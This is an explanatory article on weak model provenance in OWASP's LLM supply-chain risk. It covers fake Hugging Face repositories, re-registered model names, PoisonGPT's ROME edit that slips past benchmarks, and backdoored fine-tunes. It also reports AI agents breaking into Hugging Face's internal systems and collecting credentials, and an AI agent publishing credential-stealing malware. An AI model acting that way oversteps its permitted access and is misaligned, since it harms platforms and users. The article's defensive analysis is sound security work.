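# Weak model provenance as a supply-chain risk in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications

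## What OWASP says about the origin of models

Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of office software. Most organisations that build on an LLM download or rent access to a model that somebody else published, rather than training their own. They therefore depend on a supply chain of developers, hosting sites, converters and software libraries between the training run and the finished application. Provenance is evidence of who produced a model, what they made it from, and what anyone has done to it since. Published models usually come with little of this evidence, a supply-chain weakness called "weak model provenance".

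The phrase "weak model provenance" comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. OWASP keeps a similar list for applications built on LLMs, now in its third edition, which developers and security teams use to decide which risks to address first. The 2025 edition ranks the supply chain third, in an entry titled *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. Weak provenance is the fifth of nine risks in that entry.

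### From the developer to the application

Suppose an insurer wants an in-house assistant and chooses an open model, one whose files anyone may download. The largest files contain the weights, often billions of numbers, which are learned in training and determine how the model behaves. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" because inspecting the files gives little assurance. A person can read every number and still not know what the model will do. The insurer can rely only on the developer's account of what went into the training.

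The developer uploads the files to a hub, a site that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face. Each model there has an address of the form Author/ModelName, and the account part is its namespace. Whoever uploads the model also writes its model card, the page published with the model to describe it. At this point the insurer is trusting that the account belongs to the developer its name suggests, that nobody else can upload to it, and that the card is accurate.

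Many users never visit the hub. A cloud provider may offer the same model in its own catalogue, and the insurer then also trusts the provider to have fetched it from the right account. Researchers have shown how a catalogue can end up serving a stranger's files. If the insurer only sends requests to a model that runs on someone else's machines, it has no files to examine. *From Models to Services* (2026), a study of security for rented models, reports that services do deviate in practice from the models they advertise. It found no security framework that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request. It rates OWASP's supply-chain entry as only a partial answer because the entry covers malicious files but not the substitution of models behind a paid service.

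Or the insurer may want a model that runs on cheaper hardware, and download a quantized one, a smaller copy whose weights are stored at lower precision, often made by a third party. Rounding changes weights throughout the file, so a byte-by-byte comparison with the original can't distinguish an honest conversion from a doctored one. Repeating the conversion could show whether the file was doctored, but only if the maker has published the exact tool and settings and the process gives the same result every time. The subtitle of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Attackers can also exploit the converter itself. OWASP cites an attack, published by the security firm HiddenLayer, that used a format-conversion service to insert malicious code into models.

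Finally, the insurer's programmers load the files and build the assistant around them. They may add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. The adapter has its own author and history, and OWASP describes scenarios in which a compromised supplier provides a bad one. An employee who uses the finished assistant doesn't see where the model or the adapter came from.

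### The provenance item of 2025

OWASP writes, "Currently there are no strong provenance assurances in published models." Users have only weak evidence of a model's origin, such as a familiar account name, a high download count, or a well-written model card. OWASP says that people rely on model cards and similar documentation, but that "they offer no guarantees on the origin of the model". An impostor can copy a genuine card word for word, and the copy will look as official as the original.

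According to OWASP, an attacker can exploit this by compromising a supplier's account on a model repository or creating a similar one, and combining either with social engineering, which means deceiving people. A user who reads the address closely might notice an imitation, such as the one behind PoisonGPT, an altered model that security researchers planted on Hugging Face. Close reading doesn't help against a compromised account, because the address is genuine, so the two attacks call for different defences.

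OWASP added the item on weak model provenance in 2025. In the previous edition, where the supply chain ranked fifth, *LLM05* had no entry on provenance, only a line advising readers to use model and code signing with external suppliers. It already described an attacker who poisons a model and offers it on a marketplace. The 2025 item added an explanation of why the victim has so little to judge the model by.

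In one of the 2025 scenarios, WizardLM, an openly available language model, is removed, and an attacker exploits the continuing interest in it by publishing a fake under the same name. The fake contains malware and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input, the trigger, switches on), and users no longer have a genuine page to compare it with. OWASP labels several of its other scenarios, including PoisonGPT, as actual attacks, but it gives no such label or incident report for this one, so it is safer to read it as an illustration. OWASP also doesn't say which account published the fake. The attacker could have imitated the developer from a different account, or registered the developer's own abandoned account name, which is a route that the provenance item does not list.

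OWASP's remedy, the sixth of ten mitigations in the entry, is to use only models from "verifiable sources" and to run third-party integrity checks with signing and file hashes. OWASP presents this only as a way "to compensate for the lack of strong model provenance". It doesn't define "verifiable", although the weakness it is addressing is a shortage of ways to verify a source. The trade outlet SC Media makes the advice more specific by telling readers to stick to repositories maintained by verified organisations or trusted developers, and to be wary of copies uploaded by individuals and files without clear authorship. Following this rule would keep the insurer away from many imitations, but it would also steer the insurer towards a verified account that someone else had taken over.

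### Provenance, integrity, authenticity and safety

Integrity, authenticity, safety and provenance are distinct properties, though writers on the subject often conflate some of them. For example, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents provenance tracking as a way to ensure "integrity and transparency". Integrity means that the bytes on the user's disk are the bytes the publisher released. Authenticity means that the publisher is who the user thinks it is. Safety means that the model is harmless. Provenance is wider than integrity and authenticity because it includes the model's history (the data, the parent model and any later conversion), but even a complete history does not make a model safe.

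Another of OWASP's scenarios shows that knowing a model's true origin does not reveal whether it has a backdoor. An attacker fine-tunes a popular open model, training it further on a narrower set of examples so that it does well in one field, which in OWASP's example is insurance. The attacker removes key safety features, makes sure that the model still scores highly on safety benchmarks, ties the bad behaviour to very specific triggers, and publishes the model on Hugging Face. If the attacker publishes it under their own name and an insurer downloads it, the insurer gets exactly the files the attacker released, from a page that names the right person, and the model is still backdoored. Knowing its origin would still help the insurer, who could decline to trust an unknown publisher or, once somebody finds the backdoor, trace which other models descend from this one.

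The tools that OWASP recommends deal with integrity and authenticity. One of them is the file hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash method, produces a 256-bit value whatever the file's size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value. The developer releases the model file and publishes its hash. A user then computes the hash of the file they downloaded and accepts the file if the two hashes match.

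Whether the check detects a replaced file depends on where the user got H(M). If an attacker controls the page that hosts both the download and H(M), the attacker can replace M with a malicious file X and H(M) with H(X). The hashes will then match, but this shows only that the attacker's file arrived undamaged. A hash is useful when it comes from a source the attacker does not control, such as the developer's own website or a record the user made before the attack.

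A digital signature removes the need for a separate path for every file. It is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a given key or identity approved certain data. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Model signing means signing the hashes of a model's files so that users can check the files' integrity and the signer's identity. An attacker who controls only the page can replace the files and hashes but cannot forge the developer's signature. The attacker can still sign malicious files with their own key, so users have to know whose signature to expect.

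An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made, for example, from what source and by what process. Whoever makes a quantized copy could sign a statement that they used a named tool to convert original weights with one hash into a file with another. The insurer's smaller copy lacks this kind of evidence. However, the signature proves only who made the statement, so a dishonest converter can still sign a false one.

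An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights or add malicious code to the files distributed with it. Tampered weights are only numbers, so they don't harm the computer that loads them, but they change the model's answers, perhaps only on one subject or after one trigger. OWASP mentions ROME, a technique for editing a model's parameters directly, as one way to do this. Malicious code is a more familiar threat, and it can attack the machine and whatever the machine can reach before anyone has asked the model a question. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle format, can carry code that runs as the file opens, and a repository may also include scripts for loading the model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes web attacks that inject executable malware from attacks that modify the model's behaviour, and it lists scalable ways of verifying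 model provenance among the tasks for future research.

Defences against malicious code are more advanced. Scanners can search files for suspicious instructions, and formats such as safetensors, which store a model's weights without executable code, remove one common place to hide malware. Neither measure can verify that the weights are the right ones. OWASP's example of a fake WizardLM contained both malware and backdoors, so users would have needed to check both the code and the weights.

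### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) lists the new edition on a page dated 3 August 2026. Press accounts disagree about the order of the ten risks, and the project's September announcement (OWASP, 2026) gives only one position, placing Excessive Agency, the risk from models with more tools or permissions than they need, third. The best guides to the other positions are two accounts that work from the document itself, and both put Supply Chain fourth, as LLM04:2026. They are *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by Invicti (2026), a security vendor, and *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* by Eric (2026), a practitioner's post checked against OWASP's PDF. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also names Supply Chain directly after the top three. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* puts it fifth, but that table also lists Improper Output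 Handling sixth, while the article's text says it fell to tenth.

Supply Chain dropped from third to fourth because Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, so the drop is weak evidence of how seriously OWASP takes the supply chain. Data and Model Poisoning is still directly behind Supply Chain, as it was in 2025.

For the first time, OWASP also compared its experts' opinions with a record of real incidents. Invicti reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend) finished first but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.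 OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams working hard to prevent such attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

These accounts give only Supply Chain's combined rank, not its rank on each measure. Given the weighting, fourth place could reflect a strong vote and a thin record, or respectable results on both. There is some reason to expect a thin record on provenance, because a company that never discovers it installed an impostor's model can't report it.

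The new edition still addresses provenance. Eric describes LLM04:2026 as covering risks in the origin of pre-trained models, adapters, packages and datasets, and Invicti notes that it "includes artifact-trust failure". That phrase is broader than "weak model provenance", which suggests that OWASP folded the 2025 item into a wider one. A merger would fit the rest of the edition, since the security company Mend.io observes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that OWASP chose consolidation over new categories. But these are summaries, and they do not show whether the 2025 item keeps its own heading or wording.

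The new edition, which Invicti quotes, advises developers to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to design the rest of the application to prevent serious damage. This partly protects against a model of uncertain origin. If the insurer's assistant cannot send money or delete records, a backdoor in its weights cannot make it do so. But Eric points out that a compromised model or component persists across requests, so permissions on individual requests cannot replace provenance checks. The insurer's assistant could stay within its permissions and still give staff wrong answers about a policy.

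## Fake publishers and taken-over accounts

An attacker can pass as a trusted publisher by imitating the publisher's account or breaking into it, and OWASP's provenance item covers both. Imitation is usually easier, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account with a plausible name.

### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter (openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face), a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malicious code that researchers found in that repository on 7 May.

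The model had exactly the same name as the original but came from the account "Open-OSS" instead of "openai". HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, though that term usually means registering a likely misspelling of another name. "Open-OSS" is an unlikely typo for "openai", so it probably worked because it was plausible. OSS is a common abbreviation for open-source software, and OpenAI had already used it for its gpt-oss models.

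The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's own PDF about the model, so a reader who checked the link would have found a document that matched the page. The only difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file from it. That file started a loader script, which first ran decoy code with fake training output. A function named as an integrity check then fetched instructions from a public text-sharing site and ran them out of sight. On Windows, the result was a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently. Because the instructions were stored on another site, the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository.

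The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending page, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is better for the likes than for the downloads. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two formats, either a first name, a last name and digits (504 accounts) or an adjective, a noun and digits (153 accounts). HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads and no count of infected computers.

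All of these signals were easy to produce. Copying a model card takes seconds. Likes need accounts, but accounts are free and a program can make them in bulk. Hugging Face counts a download when something requests certain files from a repository, whether or not a new person makes the request. The trending page ranks repositories by recent attention, so first place largely reflected the same faked activity and did not independently confirm the likes and downloads. It also exposed real users to the fake repository.

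The attacker did not control the openai account, which would have been much harder to get. Anyone who followed the link to the model from OpenAI's website would have reached the right page, but people who searched the hub for "privacy filter" or browsed what was popular that day had to notice the account name to spot the fake.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, anthfu, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its instructions from the same address. The account had uploaded all six on 24 April, under names based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the Privacy Filter copy also followed anthfu. This suggests that one operator was trying out several popular names.

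### Fake Qwen2 models and silent scanners

The security firm Pluto Security uncovered a longer campaign that began in September 2026. It involved 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

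The attack relied on a setting called trust_remote_code, which allows Python code that comes with a model to run on the user's machine. Some legitimate models need it because their design isn't yet in the standard software. If the user switched it on, the malicious script ran before any weights loaded, and the attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw. Leaving the setting off would have stopped this campaign. But in June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a bug in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that let a doctored configuration file run code even with the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

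Hugging Face scans uploads with tools from several security companies. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog did not flag the fake Qwen2 models because, as Antipov explains, they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for harmful behaviour in Python code. Such behaviour is hard to recognise automatically because a script that downloads and starts a program could be a miner or an ordinary installer, depending on what the program does afterwards.

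Scanners also missed a simpler fake. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a repository that had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. The supposed model was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Each of the hub's scanners either showed "No issue" or had not yet reached the file. "No issue" means only that a scanner recognised nothing bad, though a user could easily take it for approval. The smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights, which take up roughly a gigabyte at the usual precision. That is about a hundred thousand times the size of this file, so anyone who looked at the file's size could have known that it wasn't a language model.

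In November, JFrog caught an AI agent publishing a fake Llama model that contained a credential stealer instead of weights, as reported in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Downloads, infections and takedowns

By 28 October the most popular fake Qwen2 model had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warns that download counts don't show how many servers were infected. Mirrors, automated tools and researchers investigating the malware all add to the count, as does a server that downloads the model again at every restart. The attacker may also have added fake downloads, as HiddenLayer suspects in the Privacy Filter case. A real download did harm only if the user allowed the code to run.

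Pluto Security also found that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and that nine machines, apparently from one cluster, had started mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later. Both findings are consistent with far fewer than 28,412 infections. Neither gives a reliable count, though, because a miner earns almost nothing if an administrator removes it quickly, and the attacker may have used other wallets.

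Removing the fakes helped only for a while. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto Security published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

Copies also spread to other sites. In late November, Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face had found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. GGUF is a file format that people often use for quantized models on their own computers. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which are not the same as infections. The five repositories are a tiny share of the total, but this kind of scan can't count fakes that Hugging Face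 has already removed or detect tricks it wasn't built to find.

Two days later, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Ollama, another site that distributes models, was still offering one of the files. KIberblick identified it without downloading the model, because its SHA-256 hash matched that of the known malicious file. Once somebody has identified a bad file, anyone can use its hash to recognise an exact copy under any name and on any site, or on their own disk, where a takedown has no effect.

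### Look-alike names and verified badges

A 2025 study looked for imitation on Hugging Face by comparing 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones. Based on name similarity alone, it found 1,574 that might be squatting on a popular model's name. About 164 of these (10.4%) also had characteristics that the researchers considered suspicious and harmful.

The gap between the two numbers is unsurprising, because people who quantize or fine-tune a model usually keep its name and add a suffix. This helps users find legitimate copies but also makes impersonations harder to spot. The researchers found 625 look-alike datasets, and 42.2% of a sample of these showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Of 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had look-alike names, and about 15 of those (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent. The three percentages measure different things, so they don't show that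 datasets are worse than models. The count of models could also miss an imitation like the Privacy Filter copy, because the original was only a few weeks old and may not have been among the 100 most downloaded.

Imitators also use the names of companies that aren't known for publishing models. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists accounts under the names of Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson and 23andMe, among others. Someone who finds a model under Visa's name may have no genuine Visa page to compare it with.

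Hugging Face's main defence against impostors is the verified badge. An organisation gets one by demonstrating that it controls an associated web domain, as *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) explains. The badge is much better evidence of a publisher's identity than likes or downloads, because an impostor can't easily get control of a company's domain. But the study found that few organisations had verified themselves at the time, so users couldn't treat a missing badge as a warning.

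Protect AI adds that users can easily overlook a missing badge on the website, and that a program fetching a model by its address got no indication of whether the organisation was verified. Many companies download models this way, with a script written months earlier. If the insurer's programmer copied the wrong address into such a script, it would keep downloading the model from there without anyone seeing the page with the missing badge.

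### PoisonGPT and altered weights

PoisonGPT, a demonstration from 2023, changed a model's answers, whereas the fakes of 2026 attacked the user's computer or tried to get an AI agent to do so. The French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it with ROME, the editing technique that OWASP mentions. ROME finds the part of the network that links a subject to a fact about it and adjusts the weights there so that the subject leads to a different answer. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. Mithril Security uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

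The company also ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a toxic language benchmark, and their accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen has nothing to do with moon landings, so the edited model could pass it easily. A test of general knowledge would hardly have done better, because benchmarks average over many questions and an attacker can target a single one. If one question in 10,000 concerned the first man on the moon, the edit would lower the model's score by 0.01 percentage points.

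Malware scanners can't detect an edit like this either. PoisonGPT shows that such an attack is possible, but not that anyone has used one against real users. Criminals may prefer malware because stolen passwords and mined cryptocurrency bring in money directly. Altered models may also be in use without anyone noticing, since a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Access to the genuine account

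A careful user could have caught the missing "h" in EleuterAI, but a stolen account comes with its real name, badge and download history.

The simplest way to take over an account is to use a leaked access token, a string of characters that a program sends to the hub in place of a password. Developers sometimes publish code that contains their tokens. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the firm Lasso Security found exposed tokens that gave access to more than 600 accounts at organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. A token with write permission would have let a stranger replace the files at an address that users trusted. Lasso Security did not report that anyone had used the tokens to alter a model.

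Hugging Face has since withdrawn tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, and it now offers fine-grained ones that work only for chosen repositories and actions. It also scans uploaded files for secrets that users left in them by mistake. These controls limit what a thief can do with one token, but a token that the insurer's supplier uses to publish a model must be able to change that model, so a thief who steals it can change the model too. Fine-grained tokens also protect only the publishers who choose to use them.

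In 2024, HiddenLayer found an attack that didn't depend on a publisher's carelessness. Hugging Face ran a service that converted models from older formats, such as pickle, into safetensors. A bot then submitted each converted model to its owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The service had to open a file to convert it, and opening a malicious file ran the code inside. HiddenLayer's researchers built such a file and used it to impersonate the bot. An attacker could have done the same to send altered models to other repositories as routine conversions, and an owner who accepted one would have published it under the genuine name. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that the attack could also have exposed users' repositories and let the attacker replace their models.

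This was also a demonstration of access. The underlying weakness has since become less common. Since 2025, PyTorch, which produced most of these older files, has loaded weights but blocked arbitrary code by default. More publishers also release safetensors files themselves, which removes the need for conversion. Neither change would protect an owner who accepts a pull request because of the name on it.

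### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

An attacker who breaks into the hub itself may not need a publisher's account. AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company processed datasets. The agents ran code on one machine, collected credentials from it and moved on to several internal clusters. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model the agents were using. On 21 July, OpenAI said they were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

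Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but it reported only "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications it hosts for users). That second statement depends on how thoroughly the company searched and what its logs recorded, and it didn't explain in its disclosure how it looked for altered models.

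Some later accounts lost this distinction. SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that no public models had been tampered with, whereas Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported only that the company had seen no evidence of tampering. SANS may well be right, since OpenAI's models were attempting a test and Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not establish that "no write access existed". The intruder did have access to internal systems, and the disclosure doesn't make clear whether that access would have allowed it to change a published model.

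Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Users who had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could also compare it with the hash of a new download of the same version.

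## Re-registered model names

If a trusted publisher gives up its address, an attacker can register that exact address without breaking into anything. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this works on Hugging Face and on cloud platforms that take models from it.

### Deleted and transferred accounts

A program that uses a model usually contains the model's name in the form Author/ModelName. When the program runs, a library such as Transformers sends the name to Hugging Face, which returns whatever files it currently holds under that name. The request doesn't include any record of who owned the account when the programmer typed the name. Only one account can have a given name at a time, but the name can belong to different publishers over time. Unit 42 found that when someone deletes a user or organisation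 account, anyone can register its name.

Unit 42 explains the danger with a fictional organisation, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Diagnostic tools and medical platforms fetch the model as DentalAI/toothfAIry. DentalAI then deletes its account, and every request for the model fails with a 404 error. If an attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a doctored model called toothfAIry, the requests succeed again and return the attacker's files. The failed requests give users some warning, because a team whose product has stopped working will probably investigate. But a script that runs only when somebody installs the product may not make any requests between the account's deletion and the attacker's upload.

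In a second scenario, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, transfers the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* lists transfers between organisations as a supported move. The hub then redirects requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry with code 307. Users don't need to change their code, and many won't know that the model has moved. If an attacker then registers DentalAI and uploads a model named toothfAIry, the new repository takes precedence over the redirect, and users' software starts loading the attacker's model instead of the genuine one. Because this happens without any interruption, SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* describes this version as less likely to raise suspicion.

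Hugging Face intends a new repository created under an old name to replace the redirect from that name. In the forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos complained that the hub still redirected an old name after he had created a new repository there. Someone replied that his browser's stored data was the cause and mentioned a change that should fix the problem for good. Replacing the redirect is sensible when the same person owns both repositories, but the hub also does it when a stranger owns the new one.

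### Demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, has a catalogue called Model Garden from which customers can deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can run on Vertex AI, but not who owns the model's address. Unit 42 checked whether each listed model's author still had a Hugging Face account and found several verified models whose authors had deleted theirs.

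The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model under the old model's name, containing code that would connect back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code ran and gave them control of the environment it ran in. That environment was a dedicated container, which separates a program from the rest of the system, and it had only limited scope within Google's cloud.

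The Unit 42 researchers did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, whose catalogue also listed models from author accounts that no longer existed. They gained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the server that runs the model and answers requests to it. Unit 42 describes this as an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. How far an attacker could go would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to access. The researchers don't report reaching another customer's data on either platform. They removed the malicious code from their models afterwards.

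### Open-source projects and other catalogues

Unit 42 searched GitHub for projects that fetch models from Hugging Face to find out how many depended on abandoned names. It extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name was free to register. Thousands of repositories were susceptible, including some popular ones. Some pointed to deleted models, while others pointed to transferred models and still worked normally. Unit 42 doesn't give an exact count or say how many of the projects are still in use, so the number of people at risk could be much smaller or larger than the number of repositories suggests.

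The names also appeared outside the code that loads models, in model cards, documentation, example notebooks and default settings. A default is easy to miss because the program uses it only when the user doesn't choose a model.

Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face. Unit 42 found several with reusable names but didn't report a takeover there. If a catalogue like Kaggle fetches a model after an attacker has taken over the model's name, the catalogue's users get the attacker's files without ever contacting Hugging Face. A catalogue that copied the model earlier would still have the original, unless it had since refreshed its copy. Customers usually can't see when a catalogue fetches its files or whether it keeps refreshing them.

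These were all demonstrations by researchers. Neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports a criminal re-registering a model's name and using it against real users. This is only weak evidence that no one has, because a re-registered account looks like an ordinary one and Hugging Face has no public archive of past names that outsiders could check for changes of owner.

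### The AIJacking report of 2023

Legit Security described this weakness two years before Unit 42, though the lack of an archive was an obstacle. Its *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* calls the attack "AIJacking". The researchers renamed one of their own test accounts and found that a new account could take the old name. A publisher could therefore expose its users by changing its name, without deleting anything.

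Legit Security's researchers then collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, which stores past versions of web pages, and tried each one on Hugging Face. When the site redirected them, they checked whether the account had changed its name. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected many more, since the Wayback Machine had not saved every page. One was ai-forever, formerly sberbank-ai, and the researchers took over the old name. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, though that figure doesn't measure how many programs still used the old address.

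Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for retiring popular names, which makes them permanently unavailable. The mechanism had not retired sberbank-ai, and staff added the name to the blocklist by hand after the report. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Hugging Face retired the most popular names automatically and left less popular ones to staff. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that this could scale. Unit 42's 2025 findings support his doubt, because the abandoned names it registered included those of models that two large cloud providers had chosen to list.

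### Responses from the platforms

Unit 42 told Google about its findings in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This blocks the method the researchers used, provided that the scan runs before someone else registers the author's name. If an attacker registered a name within hours of its deletion, a scan that looked only for missing authors would not flag the model.

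The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek reports any change either company made in response. Unit 42 wrote in September 2025 that the core issue remained a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone.

*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states that Hugging Face still allows people to reuse the names of deleted accounts. The study is about Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts, and shows that their web addresses can also be reused. Each address joins the account name and the Space's name with a hyphen, so two different pairs of names can produce the same address. When an owner deletes a Space, somebody else can create one that takes over its address, and any website that displayed the old Space will display the new one. Of the 152 websites the researchers found displaying Spaces, nine were open to this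 attack. The researchers also counted 5,069 deleted Spaces in 30 days in 2025, which suggests that abandoned addresses are common, although the figure is not a count of deleted accounts.

An attacker can also register a name before an organisation that is likely to want it. The attacker creates a private Space under that name, obtains a token for it and deletes everything. The token remains valid for 24 hours. If the organisation registers the name in that time and creates a Space with the same name as the deleted one, the attacker can use the token to enter it. The attacker can repeat the process to keep a valid token ready. Such names are often easy to guess, since about half of the 8,462 organisations with Spaces used the same name on GitHub.

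Hugging Face's rules for renamed accounts are less clear. In the 2026 forum thread *How to change your username*, a non-staff participant searched the public documentation and found a promise to redirect the old address of a single renamed or transferred repository, but no such promise for a whole organisation. The participant also found nothing about whether the hub reserves the old name or for how long. Another user reported that an account could change its name only once.

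### Permanent retirement and its costs

Hugging Face could end this kind of attack by never letting anyone register a used name again. The old address would then either redirect to the right place or fail. But a strict rule against reuse would also have blocked two legitimate transfers. In May 2025, a member of the Debian operating system project noticed an organisation called "debian" on Hugging Face and didn't know who controlled it. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, reports that Hugging Face transferred the name to the project. In the other case, MaxwellMeyer had given his personal account his company's name and then couldn't create an organisation under it, so staff renamed his account to free the name.

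Mistakes in registering a name also become permanent. In *Cannot recreate org. Namespace taken*, a user of Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, had created an organisation from the wrong account and tried to delete it. It seemed to be gone, but the user couldn't recreate it because the name was still taken.

GitHub restricts the reuse of high-impact names only, and Gu and colleagues recommend that model hubs do the same. This leaves most names free, but the hub has to judge which ones matter, and download counts are a poor guide. A model that a few hospitals use for diagnosis may have far fewer downloads than a popular toy model. A safer rule would be to retire every name that has ever hosted a public model and let staff release one after checking who is asking. This would have allowed the Debian transfer, but it would mean more work for staff and longer waits for users.

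GitHub also treats actions (reusable steps in an automated process) more strictly than other content. It normally redirects requests for a renamed repository, but if the repository hosts an action, processes that use it will fail with an error, according to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*. The failure is inconvenient, but it forces the user to find out where the action has gone. Model hubs could also return an error instead of redirecting requests for renamed models that carry code.

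Retiring names doesn't prevent someone from taking over an account that still exists. Antipov (2026) reports in *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro* that in November 2026 researchers took over the account behind Kokoro, a popular speech model, by registering its developer's lapsed web domain and resetting the password, though they published no altered weights.

### Requests for one exact version

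Users can protect themselves without waiting for the hub to change its rules by pinning a revision, which means requesting the version of a model with a particular commit hash instead of the latest version. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository in Git, a system that records every change as a version called a commit. Each commit is identified by a hash computed from the files and the commits before it. For a large file such as the weights, the commit contains the file's own hash, so changing a single weight also changes the commit hash.

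Suppose a clinic's programmer tests and approves toothfAIry, then writes that version's commit hash into the clinic's software. A second clinic's software specifies only the name DentalAI/toothfAIry. The two clinics get the following results.

| Situation | Request without a hash | Request with the tested version's hash |
|---|---|---|
| DentalAI still owns the model | Latest version | Tested version |
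| Dentalligence owns it and the redirect works | Latest version from Dentalligence | Tested version from Dentalligence |
| DentalAI has deleted its account and models | Error | Error |
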